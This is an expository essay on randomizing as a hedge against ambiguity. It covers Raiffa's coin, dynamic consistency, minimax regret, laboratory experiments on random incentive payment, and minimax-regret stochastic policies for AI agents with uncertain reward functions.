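Raiffa's bet uses a fair coin to choose between two ambiguous bets, which should please an ambiguity-averse person. But the last row also describes a bet on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it is black. Described this way, the bet uses an ambiguous urn to choose between two unambiguous bets, which should displease her. The usual framework allows for the first reaction and excludes the second.

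In their model the agent gives each colour a *capacity*, a weight that works like a probability except that the weights need not add up to 1. Let red and black each have a capacity of 0.3, and let utility be linear in money. The bet on heads is then worth $5 and the bet on red $3. Raiffa's bet is worth $5 if the agent reasons from the ball to the coin, but only $3 if she reasons from the coin to the ball, because after either coin result she holds a $3 bet.

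Monet and Vergopoulos consider the two timings equally plausible in general and note that many problems do not specify which applies. They still favour putting the coin toss first in a theory of ambiguity aversion, because the usual order limits how ambiguity-averse an agent can be. That is a good reason for a theorist who wants to describe strong aversion, but it does not help the doctor decide whether to toss the coin.

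### Wanting to toss again

Suppose the agent judges the draw, decides to toss, and then recalculates after the coin lands. In the 49% version of the bet, the coin has landed heads, and she holds a bet on one colour in the unknown urn with a largest regret of 1. Switching to the 49% bet would reduce that to 0.51, and another toss would reduce it to 0.50. She should therefore toss again for the same reason she tossed the first time, and Kuzmics and colleagues note that this repeats "ad infinitum". If she runs out of tosses, she takes the 49% bet.

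The same happens in the running example, where another draw has a worst-case expected regret of 0.171, while the action she holds has a largest regret of 0.3 or 0.4. She can't avoid this by redrawing until she gets B, because that amounts to choosing B for certain, which has a largest regret of 0.3. An AI agent that redraws its policy whenever it reconsiders has the same problem.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if she still wants to carry out her best plan when the time comes. For Raiffa's bettor, this means that betting on red must become best after heads and betting on black best after tails. But the coin carries no information about the urn, so her preferences between the colours should not change when it lands. Bade (2022) proves in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* that an agent must be a Bayesian if she is weakly ambiguity-averse, is dynamically consistent and does not change her preferences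 in response to the results of independent coins. Anyone who is strictly ambiguity-averse therefore has to give up one of the other two properties.

Giving up consistency altogether also has a drawback. In Bade's example, an event has a probability of 60%, and an agent can bet on it, bet against it or take a lottery that wins exactly half the time and pays a slightly smaller prize. Before choosing, she receives a signal, L or R. L means either that the event occurred and a ball from the unknown urn is yellow, or that it did not occur and the ball is black. R covers the remaining cases. After either signal she can no longer say how likely the event is, so she may choose the lottery, even though she would have done better to ignore the signal.

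Bade therefore proposes agents who stick to their plans after learning something about the world but not after learning how a coin landed. Such an agent foresees that she will not follow Raiffa's coin toss, so she takes the bet with known odds from the start.

### Obeying the coin, or doing without it

The most practical reply is for the bettor to bind herself by having someone else toss the coin and place the bet, as experimenters sometimes do for their subjects. A doctor who operates as soon as the coin lands has no time to reconsider, though one who prescribes a daily pill can do so every morning. Binding ensures that the draw takes effect, but it does not show that she was right to want the draw, since after the toss her own rule would require her to break free if she could. She has to give her earlier judgement authority over her later one, and minimax regret does not specify which should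 prevail.

She could instead treat the whole plan as the object of her choice. "Red if heads, black if tails" has an expected regret of at most one half in every state, and this is still true of the plan after the coin lands heads. When she then bets on red, she is completing a plan she still approves of. This reasoning requires her to count the bet on black after tails, which can no longer happen. Many decision theorists object that only what can still happen should matter, a principle they call *consequentialism*. (Battigalli and colleagues use the same word for a different condition, indifference between actions with the same consequences.) According to *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), accounting for ambiguity aversion usually means giving up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Hill (2020) disagrees,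 arguing that the standard treatments have misformalised dynamic consistency and that a better version removes the tension.

The remaining reply is to deny that the coin hedges. An agent who judges a coin toss only by the actions it might select sees no benefit in tossing, so she never has to decide whether to obey the result. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and Dynamic Consistency*, show that dynamic consistency implies this indifference when the coin is tossed before the state is realized, although their agent can still strictly prefer some draws that take place afterwards.

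This position is consistent but has an awkward result. If the agent must choose between Raiffa's coin and a bet with a known 1% chance of winning, she takes the 1% bet, although the coin would win half the time whatever the urn holds. She does so because after the toss she would hold a bet with a largest regret of 1, while the 1% bet has a largest regret of 0.99. A partial denial makes the result less extreme. With weight λ in the regret illustration, she prefers any known chance above λ/2 to the coin, so at λ = 0.5 she would accept a 26% chance in place of 50%.

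Kuzmics and colleagues call a theory monotone if an agent never chooses one option when another is better in every state, and they class the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang as not monotone. Someone who denies that the coin hedges can answer that Raiffa's bet is not better in every state once the state includes the coin's result. If the coin lands heads and the urn is all black, Raiffa's bet loses for certain and the 1% bet does not. The disagreement is therefore about whether the state should include the coin's result. Treating the coin as an ordinary known chance seems more natural, since the agent knows that it is fair but doesn't know anything comparable about the urn. It is hard to see what she gains by preferring a 1% chance of winning to a 50% chance.

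### Choosing as if one had a prior

Anyone who can randomize and is sure to obey the result chooses like a Bayesian. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, derives this from a theorem that Wald published in 1947. With two states, each action can be plotted as a point showing its welfare in one state against its welfare in the other. Mixtures fill in the area between these points, so the available options form a convex region. A sensible agent picks a point on its outer edge, where no other point is better in both states. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives probabilities for which the chosen point maximizes expected welfare.

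The 49% bet shows the effect of committing to Raiffa's coin. A Bayesian would take the bet only if she gave each colour in the unknown urn a probability of at most 49%, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. An agent who can commit to the coin also declines the bet, and a Bayesian who considered the colours equally likely might toss the coin too. Kuzmics stresses that even Wald's minimax rule leads to choices that a Bayesian could make. In the running example, the best mixture is also optimal for a Bayesian with the least favourable prior, which gives the high yield a probability of 3/7.

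The result describes her choices, and she need not hold any such belief. In Kuzmics's result, her preferences can violate expected utility even though her choices are consistent with it. Explaining her choices in different problems may also require different priors. Suppose that in the low state B improves from 0.2 to 0.4, while A still yields 0.5 and B still yields 0.9 in the high state. She now draws B with probability 4/5, which a Bayesian would be willing to do only if the high state had a probability of 1/5. A Bayesian who had kept the earlier prior of 3/7 would choose B outright. The prior that explains her choice has changed, although she has learned nothing about the states.

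Bade extends the argument to agents who receive signals before they act and finds that a Bayesian could have made any dynamically consistent choice. If people can toss a coin and they act on the result, an observer who sees their choices in only one decision problem cannot tell whether they dislike ambiguity.

### What belongs on the menu

The prior changes with the problem because regret depends on the *menu*, the set of options that supplies the benchmark. This dependence also makes the rule hard to describe with ordinary axioms, which concern a single ranking of all options. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) instead applies axioms to a *choice correspondence*, which lists the options an agent would choose from each menu. The paper unifies several models of minimax regret in this form and extends one of them to menus that are closed under randomization, which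 contain every mixture of their members.

Closing a menu can change the agent's choice. In the running example, she chooses B when the menu contains only A and B, but she chooses the mixture when the menu is closed. An observer who did not know about the draw would then see her take A three times in seven. If she judged only the actions drawn, she would choose B from both menus.

Stoye also uses menu effects to define ambiguity. Treatment C, which the doctor would never prescribe, earlier reversed her ranking of A and B by raising the benchmark by 15 months if B is weak. If she had a probability p that B is strong, adding C would raise the expected regrets of A and B by the same amount, 15(1 − p), and leave their ranking unchanged. A rejected option can change the ranking only when she has no single prior. If someone who follows a rule of this family changes her choices in this way, that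 is evidence that she perceives ambiguity.

Menus also change as options expire. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether an expired option should still count in the benchmark. Suppose the doctor can order C only until noon.

| Largest regret in months | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, with C available | 30 | 35 | A |
| Afternoon, C no longer counts | 30 | 20 | B |
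| Afternoon, C still counts | 30 | 35 | A |

If C drops out of the benchmark, she plans in the morning to prescribe A but prescribes B in the afternoon, although she has learned nothing in between. Halpern and Leung explain procrastination in a similar way: a student plans to start work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes her options have changed and she prefers to wait another day. They prove that an agent who keeps forgone options in the menu and receives no new information never reverses her plans. Consequentialists reply that it is irrational to care about what one can no longer do. But for a rule that measures distance from the best option, that principle would eliminate regret altogether once the doctor has acted. If she has already given A and only available options count, A is the only option left and her regret is zero in every state. Her largest regret after the coin toss can be 30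 only if B still counts.

Keeping forgone options in the benchmark does not ensure that she follows the coin toss. Halpern and Leung show that keeping them is not enough to prevent reversals once information arrives, and the result of the toss tells her which branch of her plan she is on. Before the toss, her plan to prescribe A after heads and B after tails has a worst-case expected regret of 15 months. After heads, with A and B both still in the benchmark and still available, the largest regret is 30 months for A and 20 for B, so she wants to prescribe B.

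## Laboratory experiments: whether people use randomization as a hedge

The doctor's coin raises the questions of whether people want to randomize beforehand and whether they follow the result afterwards. Economists have studied the first question in experiments with bags of chips and boxes of balls. They had a practical reason to, since their usual way of paying subjects may itself provide this kind of randomization.

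### The coin in the payment scheme

Experimenters usually have to ask more than one question to learn whether someone dislikes ambiguity. Suppose a subject can bet on drawing a red chip from a bag with one red and one blue chip, or from a bag with unknown contents. If she picks the known bag, she may dislike ambiguity, or she may think the other bag holds mostly blue chips. So the experimenter also asks which bag she would choose if she were betting on blue. Choosing the known bag both times reveals ambiguity aversion, as with Ellsberg's urns.

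If the experimenter paid for both answers, a subject could diversify by betting on both colours from the unknown bag. The subject would be sure to win exactly once, which would remove the ambiguity. Experimenters therefore often pay for only one answer, chosen at random, a method called the *random incentive system*. But a subject who bets on the unknown bag both times, once on each colour, then has an even chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. The random choice of question provides the same hedge as Raiffa's coin toss. An ambiguity-averse subject who uses this hedge gives the same answers as someone who doesn't mind ambiguity.

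Baillon, Halevy and Li, in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, proposed choosing the paid question before the subject answers and before the state is realized, without telling her which question it is. This prevents hedging if she judges each bet by itself, but not if she judges her two answers as one plan.

### Choosing the paid question first or last

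*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested randomization as a hedge with 434 subjects. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag for both colours gave up money to avoid ambiguity.

In the control group, 84 subjects picked a colour and then a bag, and the experimenters paid them for that single choice. Another 87 subjects answered both questions after drawing a sealed envelope that contained the question they would be paid for. A third group of 87 also answered both questions, but a die roll after the chips had been drawn determined which one they would be paid for.

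Half of the control group chose the known bag, but only 28.7% of the envelope group and 25.3% of the die group chose it for both colours. If random payment had made no difference, the three shares should have been similar. The lower shares suggest that nearly half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined the draw with their bets, while the others treated each question as if it were the only one. Each person took part in only one condition, so the results don't show which people hedged.

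The small difference between the envelope and the die was not statistically significant. Baillon and colleagues were "genuinely surprised" because they had expected the envelope to restore the ambiguity aversion hidden by the die. Subjects who combined the draw with their bets apparently did not care which came first, as the reversal-of-order axiom requires.

Careless answers could explain only a small part of the fall. Someone choosing at random picks the known bag half the time when asked one question, and picks it both times a quarter of the time when asked two. If a fifth of the subjects had answered at random and nobody had hedged, the share would have fallen by 5 percentage points. Random answers would also make the four possible pairs equally common, but in the two groups that answered both questions, 70 of 174 subjects chose the unknown bag twice, the pair that hedges.

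Two further groups, of 87 and 89 subjects, answered six questions with varying prizes. Their rates of strict ambiguity aversion were about the same as with two questions. Most of the other subjects appeared neutral or only weakly averse, and few seemed to like ambiguity. This fits hedging, which removes a reason to avoid the unknown bag without adding a reason to prefer it. But Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that subjects may have followed simple heuristics.

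In the main study, the experimenters filled the unknown bag before the subjects arrived. On Ke and Zhang's account, randomly selecting the paid question can hedge only if the selection happens after the bag is filled. A follow-up with 215 subjects therefore had the experimenters fill the bag after the selection. About 42.5% of subjects showed strict ambiguity aversion when they made a single choice, and the share was 11 percentage points lower with random payment (p = 0.093). This drop was smaller than in the main study, which is weak evidence that some people care when the bag is filled. The pandemic cut the follow-up short, and Baillon and colleagues suspect that it also changed who was willing to come to a laboratory.

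The follow-up also tested whether people randomize mentally, as if tossing a coin in their heads. Under Ke and Zhang's account, this would be useless if the unknown bag were filled after subjects had chosen, so more of them should then have picked the known bag. The experimenters found no sign of such an increase.

### A replication with a different result

In *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity* (2024, revised 2025), Aoyama and Hanaki repeated the three main conditions at four Japanese universities. They registered their plan in advance and recruited enough subjects to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

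| Showed strict ambiguity aversion | Original study | Japanese replication |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 42 of 84 (50%) | 39 of 110 (35.5%) |
| Two choices, paid question selected first | 25 of 87 (28.7%) | 51 of 112 (45.5%) |
| Two choices, paid question selected last | 22 of 87 (25.3%) | 45 of 111 (40.5%) |

In Japan, random payment was associated with slightly more ambiguity aversion, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the paid question is selected first, the counts in the table give a 95% confidence interval for the fall in ambiguity aversion of 7 to 36 percentage points in the original study. In the replication, the interval runs from a rise of 23 points to a fall of 3. The two studies' intervals also do not overlap when the paid question is selected last. The replication's data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall close to the original one.

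The gain from hedging was small in both studies. A subject who chose the unknown bag twice gained about 10 euro cents on average, or 10 yen in Japan. Aoyama and Hanaki also ran their own design with a larger gain, in which the known bet had a 45% chance of winning 1,000 yen and the hedge had a 50% chance. Subjects still did not hedge noticeably. With one choice, 44.2% showed strict ambiguity aversion, compared with 49.1% with random payment.

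Aoyama and Hanaki suggest that their subjects were more likely to consider each question separately. In earlier experiments, the estimated share of people who do this ranged from 28% to about 70%. The explanation is plausible, but neither study measured this tendency in its own subjects.

Subjects who did combine the questions might also have disliked the draw. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) model someone who thinks harder about a bet when it depends on less of the world. To evaluate a bet on the temperature in Athens, she only has to think about Athens. If a coin first decides between that bet and one on Beijing, she has to think about both cities, and she will still hold an ambiguous bet after the toss. In one of their numerical examples, two opposite bets are each worth 1/2 to her, but a coin toss between them is worth only 1/4. Such a person would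 choose the known bag twice when the paid question is selected first, which fits the Japanese result. But in the model, a draw made after the state is realized can still hedge, so the model does not explain why ambiguity aversion did not fall when the paid question was selected last.

Other experiments have tested more directly whether people like to randomize. According to Baillon and colleagues, Dominiak and Schnedler found in 2011 that only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse subjects did. In *Hedging and Ambiguity*, Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016) had subjects place two bets on one draw, with a coin toss deciding which bet counted. About half of the subjects hedged, whether or not they were ambiguity-averse, and the timing of the toss made no difference. Baillon and colleagues object that indifferent subjects choosing at random could have produced the same result.

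### Explaining the coin

People may ignore a hedge because they dislike it or because they have not understood it. Kuzmics and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing subjects short videos about Raiffa's argument. Each subject made only one paid choice, so the payment scheme added no randomization. Subjects could try to win $10 by taking a bet with a known 49% chance of winning, or by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from a box of green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Some subjects could also have a coin toss determine which colour they bet on. A fellow subject tossed the coin after the balls had been drawn, and the experimenters placed the bet, so nobody could back out.

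One video argued for tossing the coin by going through the balls that might be drawn, which is the ex ante evaluation. The other argued against the same toss by going through the coin's possible results, which is the ex post evaluation. Neither video told subjects what to choose, so the experiment tested explanations, despite the word "advice" in the paper's title.

| Video shown | Took the 49% bet, no coin on offer | Took the 49% bet, coin on offer | Took the coin |
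|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Case for the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Case against the coin | Not run | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

When the coin was on offer, a video arguing for it raised the share of subjects who chose it from 26% to 67%. Subjects who saw both videos still chose it twice as often as those who saw neither. Subjects could have worked out everything the videos said about the chances from the instructions, so many must have misunderstood the choice at first. This makes the other experiments harder to interpret, because a subject who fails to hedge may not have noticed that she could.

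After both videos, 58% of subjects took the 49% bet when there was no coin and 23% when there was one. Kuzmics and colleagues see this as support for ambiguity aversion, because people avoided the unknown box unless they had a reliable hedge. The gap is large, but they decided to test it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% without a coin could be due to chance.

The 23% are hard to explain with any of the theories. The coin was tossed after the balls had been drawn and shown, so even someone who cares about timing should have preferred its 50% chance to 49%. The mistake cost only 10 cents on average, though.

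Subjects without a real coin first watched a video suggesting that they imagine one. Only in this condition did they have to carry out the toss themselves, and they do not seem to have done it well. After hearing the argument for using a coin, 24 of them bet on green and 8 on yellow. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. The subjects who saw no video had also split 24 to 8, so the suggestion to imagine a coin may have led some people to bet on a colour without making their choice of colour random.

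Following Ellsberg, Kuzmics and colleagues call a choice normatively appealing to a person if she still makes it after thorough reflection. The two videos lasted about five minutes, which allowed only modest reflection. Longer reflection would give better evidence of what people endorse, but it could not settle whether a coin toss hedges, which theorists still dispute.

### A hedge that subjects had to find

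*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports a related experiment with an implicit fair coin flip built into the sampling. Before drawing the ball that determined payment, the experimenters drew two balls from the unknown box, replacing the first before drawing the second. Each of 27 subjects stated in advance, for each possible pair, whether she would bet on green, yellow or the known 49% chance.

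If the share of green balls is g, the chance of green then yellow is g(1 − g), and so is the chance of yellow then green. So when the two balls differ, both orders are equally likely. For any box that contains both colors, betting on green after one order and yellow after the other therefore wins half the time, which is better than taking the 49% bet after both orders.

Even so, 18 of the 27 subjects (66.7%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 83%) chose a plan that was worse than another in this way. Seventeen of them took the 49% bet after both mixed pairs, and 15 of those 17 said they would also have taken it without seeing any sample. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the same motive probably explains both choices, and that standard models of ambiguity aversion cannot correctly account for it.

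That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, which is better evidence that people overlook hidden hedges than that they reject hedges they understand. The subjects had to find the hedge themselves, and it would have raised their chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, worth 5 cents. Someone who judges only the bet she holds after the sample could also take the 49% bet on purpose, since in Saito's model she can give little weight to a draw that comes first.

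### What minimax regret predicts for these bets

None of these experiments was designed to test minimax regret against other rules, and the rule's predictions depend on which bets a subject considers available. In the study by Baillon and colleagues, the unknown bag could hold zero, one or two red chips. To apply minimax regret here, one can treat each possibility as a state and measure welfare by expected winnings.

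| Largest regret in euros | Known bag | Red from the unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Only bets on red count | 5.20 | 5.00 |
| Bets on both colours count | 5.20 | 10.20 |

A subject who follows minimax regret and considers each question separately chooses the unknown bag twice. In the control group, where she makes a single choice, she chooses the known bag if she takes both colours into account. Her answers would match the original study's pattern even though she never used the random payment as a hedge. A maximin subject who considers each question separately chooses the known bag every time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the fall from 50% to about 27% came from hedging or from a change in the menu.

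The choices with the 49% bet do not separate the two rules either, because both recommend that bet when there is no coin and the coin when there is one. An experimenter could separate them with the running example, by offering a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on a box of 100 balls, of which between 20 and 90 win. A maximin subject would take the known chance and would not want to randomize. A subject who follows minimax regret would choose the box over the known chance, but would prefer to both a random draw that gave her the box with probability 4/7 and the known chance otherwise. Letting her change her choice after seeing the result of the draw would also test whether she sticks to that result.

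## Theory of AI agents: randomizing policies across candidate reward functions

The subjects in these experiments placed only a few bets each, but an AI agent may act thousands of times in pursuit of one objective, which its designers may not have stated exactly. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why stating it exactly is hard. People struggle to put exact numbers on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, and here they would have to do so for every action in every situation. They may also confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of the situations it leads to.

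The designers can therefore end up with a set of candidate reward functions, any of which may be correct. Each candidate is a state in the sense used so far. An agent that minimizes its largest regret over the set usually has to randomize.

### Visitation frequencies

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many situations and takes one of finitely many actions. The situation and the action together fix the probabilities of the next situation. A *reward function* r assigns a number to each pair of situation and action, and a discount factor γ, which is below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The agent's *return* is its expected total of discounted rewards. (Textbooks call the situations "states", but here that word keeps its earlier meaning.)

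A *policy* specifies how the agent acts in each situation. A deterministic policy names one action for each, while a *stochastic policy* gives each action a probability. The *visitation frequency* of a situation x and an action a is the discounted total of the probabilities that the agent is in x and takes a:

f(x, a) = sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in x and takes a at step t)

The return is the sum of f(x, a) × r(x, a) over all pairs (x, a), or r · f for short. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore earn the same return whichever reward function is right.

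Suppose an agent chooses one item a day for a public library's front page, either a novel or a piece of local history. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so there is only one situation. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies of the two actions add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The librarians want the page to promote either popular reading or local knowledge, and the agent cannot tell which. Under the first candidate reward function, a novel earns 1 a day and history earns nothing, while under the second, a novel earns nothing and history earns 0.6.

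### Minimax regret over reward functions

Regret now compares a policy with the best policy for the same reward function. Regan and Boutilier define it in three stages, where f and g are the visitation frequencies of two policies:

Regret of f under r: (max over g of r · g) − r · f

Largest regret of f: the maximum of this over all candidates r

Minimax regret: the minimum of the largest regret over all f

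| Policy | Return, first candidate | Return, second candidate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1: always a novel | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Policy 2: always local history | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Policy 1 with probability 0.625, otherwise policy 2 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

The earlier formula for two actions gives policy 1 a probability of 10/(10 + 6), or 0.625, which makes the expected regret 3.75 under both candidates. Whichever candidate is right, no policy can beat this mixture by more than 3.75 in expected return.

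The reason for randomizing is geometric. The achievable visitation frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies. If the reward function is known, the return is linear in these frequencies, so it is maximized at a corner and the agent doesn't need to randomize. An agent that assigns each candidate a probability doesn't need to randomize either, because it can average the candidates into a single reward function. But the largest regret is the maximum of several linear functions, one for each candidate, and its lowest point tends to lie where two of them cross. That point is usually between corners, where the policy is randomized.

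With a finite list of candidates, linear programming can find this point. If the candidates fill a region defined by linear inequalities, such as an interval for every reward, there are too many to list. Regan and Boutilier start with a few candidates and compute the best policy against them. They then search the whole region for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, add it to the list and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. The search is the slow part. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard.

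Ruling out randomization can make the best policy harder to compute. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study worst-case planning when only a limited number of situations can have rewards that differ from their expected values. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best randomized policy efficiently in that model, but Wu and colleagues find that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one final reward can differ.

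### What the adversary sees

Regan and Boutilier describe the problem as a game like Wald's, in which the adversary must keep to one reward function throughout. They reject planning backwards one step at a time, as many methods do, because it would give the adversary too much power by letting it pick a new reward function at every step.

In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) study a game in which the adversary does have this power, because it sees each action before picking the costs and transitions for that step. They note that hedging generally requires stochastic policies, but in this game a deterministic policy is enough. In the library example, the adversary would choose the second candidate reward function whenever the agent featured a novel and the first whenever it featured a history item. The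 agent would lose 0.6 on each novel and 1 on each history item, so it would do best to feature novels every day.

Rigter and colleagues also state that their game is equivalent to the original problem if the uncertainty about each action is independent of the uncertainty about the others, but this cannot be true once stochastic policies are allowed. The earlier example meets the condition because treatment A's yield is known and only treatment B's is uncertain. Drawing B with probability 4/7 has a worst-case expected regret of 0.171 in the original problem. In the game, every policy has a worst-case expected regret of at least 0.3, because the adversary can calculate A's regret using a high yield for B and B's regret using a low one.

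### Guarantees that require a stochastic policy

A company replacing a policy may care less about finding the best one than about doing no worse than before. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore measure a new policy against the existing one, the *baseline*. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across all possible models of the environment. They consider uncertainty about transitions, but say that extending the method to rewards is straightforward.

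| Return | Model 1 | Model 2 | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action improves on the baseline in one model and equals it in the other, so only a stochastic policy guarantees an expected improvement in both. Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant factor bounds how much an agent can lose by using only deterministic policies. The result is correct but sounds more dramatic than it is, because the deterministic policies guarantee zero improvement, and any positive improvement is infinitely larger than zero. The largest regret, measured against the best policy in each model, is 1 for either action and 0.5 for the even mixture. Halving the largest regret is the most that mixing can achieve with two states.

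*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an even simpler example with uncertain rewards. An agent has two actions in a single situation. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, either deterministic policy guarantees only a return of 0, while choosing each action with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected return of 5. The example uses maximin, but minimax regret gives the same answer, as with the two bets on an urn.

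The example also shows how much the hedge depends on the agent never seeing its rewards. Grand-Clément points out that an agent able to observe its rewards would know the true reward function after one step and could earn 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. In the library, one day's feedback would cut the lowest worst-case expected regret from 3.75 to 0.375, because only the first choice would be a guess. Permanent randomization therefore makes sense only when the agent cannot observe how well it is meeting the true objective. Regan and Boutilier consider this the usual case and call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction".

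Maximin can assign no value to that feedback. If the candidates in the one-situation example include every weighted average of the two reward functions, one candidate gives a reward of 0.5 for either action. Under that candidate, the return is 5 whatever the agent learns. Grand-Clément proves that for any convex set of this kind, observing rewards does not raise the maximin guarantee. Every policy has zero regret under the equal-reward candidate, so that candidate never determines the maximum regret, and an agent that minimizes its maximum regret still benefits from learning.

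### Compromise policies

The library agent needs to randomize only because its two policies are one-sided. A historical novel about the town might earn 0.7 a day under the first candidate and 0.3 under the second. Featuring one every day would return (7, 3), with a regret of 3 under each candidate, compared with 3.75 for the best mixture of policies 1 and 2. Because the two regrets are equal and the policy is also optimal for some average of the candidates, the general condition for a gain from mixing is not met, and the agent should choose the historical novel with certainty.

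If the historical novel earned 0.4 a day under the second candidate, the compromise policy would return (7, 4), with regrets of 3 and 2. The agent could then lower the larger regret slightly by following the compromise with probability 6/7 and policy 1 otherwise, which gives a regret of 18/7, or about 2.57, under both candidates.

| Available policies | Best single policy | Best mixture | Gain from randomizing |
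|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 6) | 6 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus (7, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The same, plus (7, 4) instead | 3 | 2.57 | 0.43 |

Finding a good compromise lowers regret more than randomizing does here, but a careless search can miss it. The (7, 3) policy is optimal only for averages of the two candidates that give the first a weight between 0.3 and 0.5. Oh and Kim build their solution from policies that are each optimal for some reward function in the set, which works because their set is convex and so contains such averages. If the set held only the two candidates, the same method would keep only policies 1 and 2 and produce a mixture with regret 3.75.

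### The scale of each reward function

Doubling every reward in the second candidate raises policy 2's return under it from 6 to 12. The probability of drawing policy 1 then falls from 0.625 to 10/22, or about 0.45, and the best single policy changes from novels to history. Yet the ranking of policies under the second candidate stays the same. As Grand-Clément notes, multiplying a single reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

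Adding a constant to a candidate reward function does not affect minimax regret, because it raises the best return and the agent's own return equally, but it does affect maximin. In the library, a maximin agent draws policy 1 with probability 0.375. If the second candidate gave an extra 0.5 reward every day regardless of the action, that probability would rise to about 0.69. Minimax regret still needs a common scale for the candidates, so that one unit of regret matters equally under each of them.

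A single user can supply such a scale by answering questions about standard gambles, as Regan and Boutilier suggest. In each one, she compares an outcome with a lottery between two others. The difficulty arises when the candidates come from different people or from rival theories of what one person wants. Observing behaviour doesn't solve it, because behaviour that is optimal for a reward function is also optimal for twice that function. An agent that infers rewards from optimal behaviour alone therefore cannot learn how much is at stake.

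Designers could divide each candidate by the best return available under it. In the library example, this gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent draws each policy with probability one half. The result no longer depends on the original units, but it assumes that failing completely on either objective is equally bad. That assumption is poor if one candidate concerns the look of the page and the other concerns readers' privacy. The probability of 0.625 relies instead on the librarians' judgement that a perfect page is worth 10 on one view of its purpose and 6 on the other.

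### One draw or a draw at every step

The library agent can carry out its mixture by drawing one policy on the first day and keeping it, or by making a new draw every day, with the same expected returns. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one direction of this equivalence when it writes any stochastic policy, for finitely many steps, as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. Grand-Clément proves the other direction when all candidates share the same transitions. In that case, for any random choice among policies, there is a stochastic policy that uses only the current situation and has the same expected returns under every candidate.

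To construct the combined policy, the designer averages the original policies' visitation frequencies, weighted by each policy's probability in the draw. In each situation, she then sets each action's probability to its share of the total frequency there. If two equally likely policies choose different actions in a situation and one spends four times as long there, its action gets a probability of 80%.

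Redrawing the policy at every step does not produce the same behavior as drawing it once at the start. A robot in the middle of a corridor might have one policy that goes to the left end and another that goes to the right. The stochastic policy that matches a single draw randomizes only in the middle, because only the first policy ever visits the left half and only the second visits the right. A robot that redrew its policy at every step would wander back and forth.

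When the candidates also differ in their transitions, the agent may need to remember its history to match a single random draw of a policy. This matters for problems like those in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), where transitions, rewards and starting probabilities can all vary between candidates.

Equal averages can hide very different behaviour, as the returns under the first candidate show.

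| How the library agent mixes | Return if the first candidate is right |
|---|---|
| One draw, kept for good | 10 or 0, averaging 6.25 |
| A new draw every day | 6.25 on average, typically within about 1.1 |
| Novels for nine days, then history for good | 6.13 for certain |

A daily draw spreads the agent's actions over time, much as a planner spreads treatments over patients. The timetable in the last row does so without any randomness. Its regrets are 3.87 and 3.68, and a finer timetable could bring both to 3.75. A stochastic policy is therefore needed partly because agents are usually restricted to policies that ignore the date and the past. When an agent makes many small decisions whose rewards add up, it can often diversify over time instead of randomizing. This is an inference from the linearity of returns, and it does not apply to an agent that makes one large, irreversible choice.

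The commitment problem also differs between a single draw and daily draws. If a single draw selects policy 2, the agent's largest regret is 10, which it could lower to 3.75 by drawing again. A daily draw binds the agent for only one day, and if it considers only future rewards, it faces the same decision the next morning and would choose the same probabilities. Redrawing does the most harm when it depends on the result. If the agent accepts policy 1 at once but redraws whenever it gets policy 2, even a single redraw raises the probability of policy 1 to about 0.86 and the worst-case expected regret to 5.16.

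### One agent or many copies

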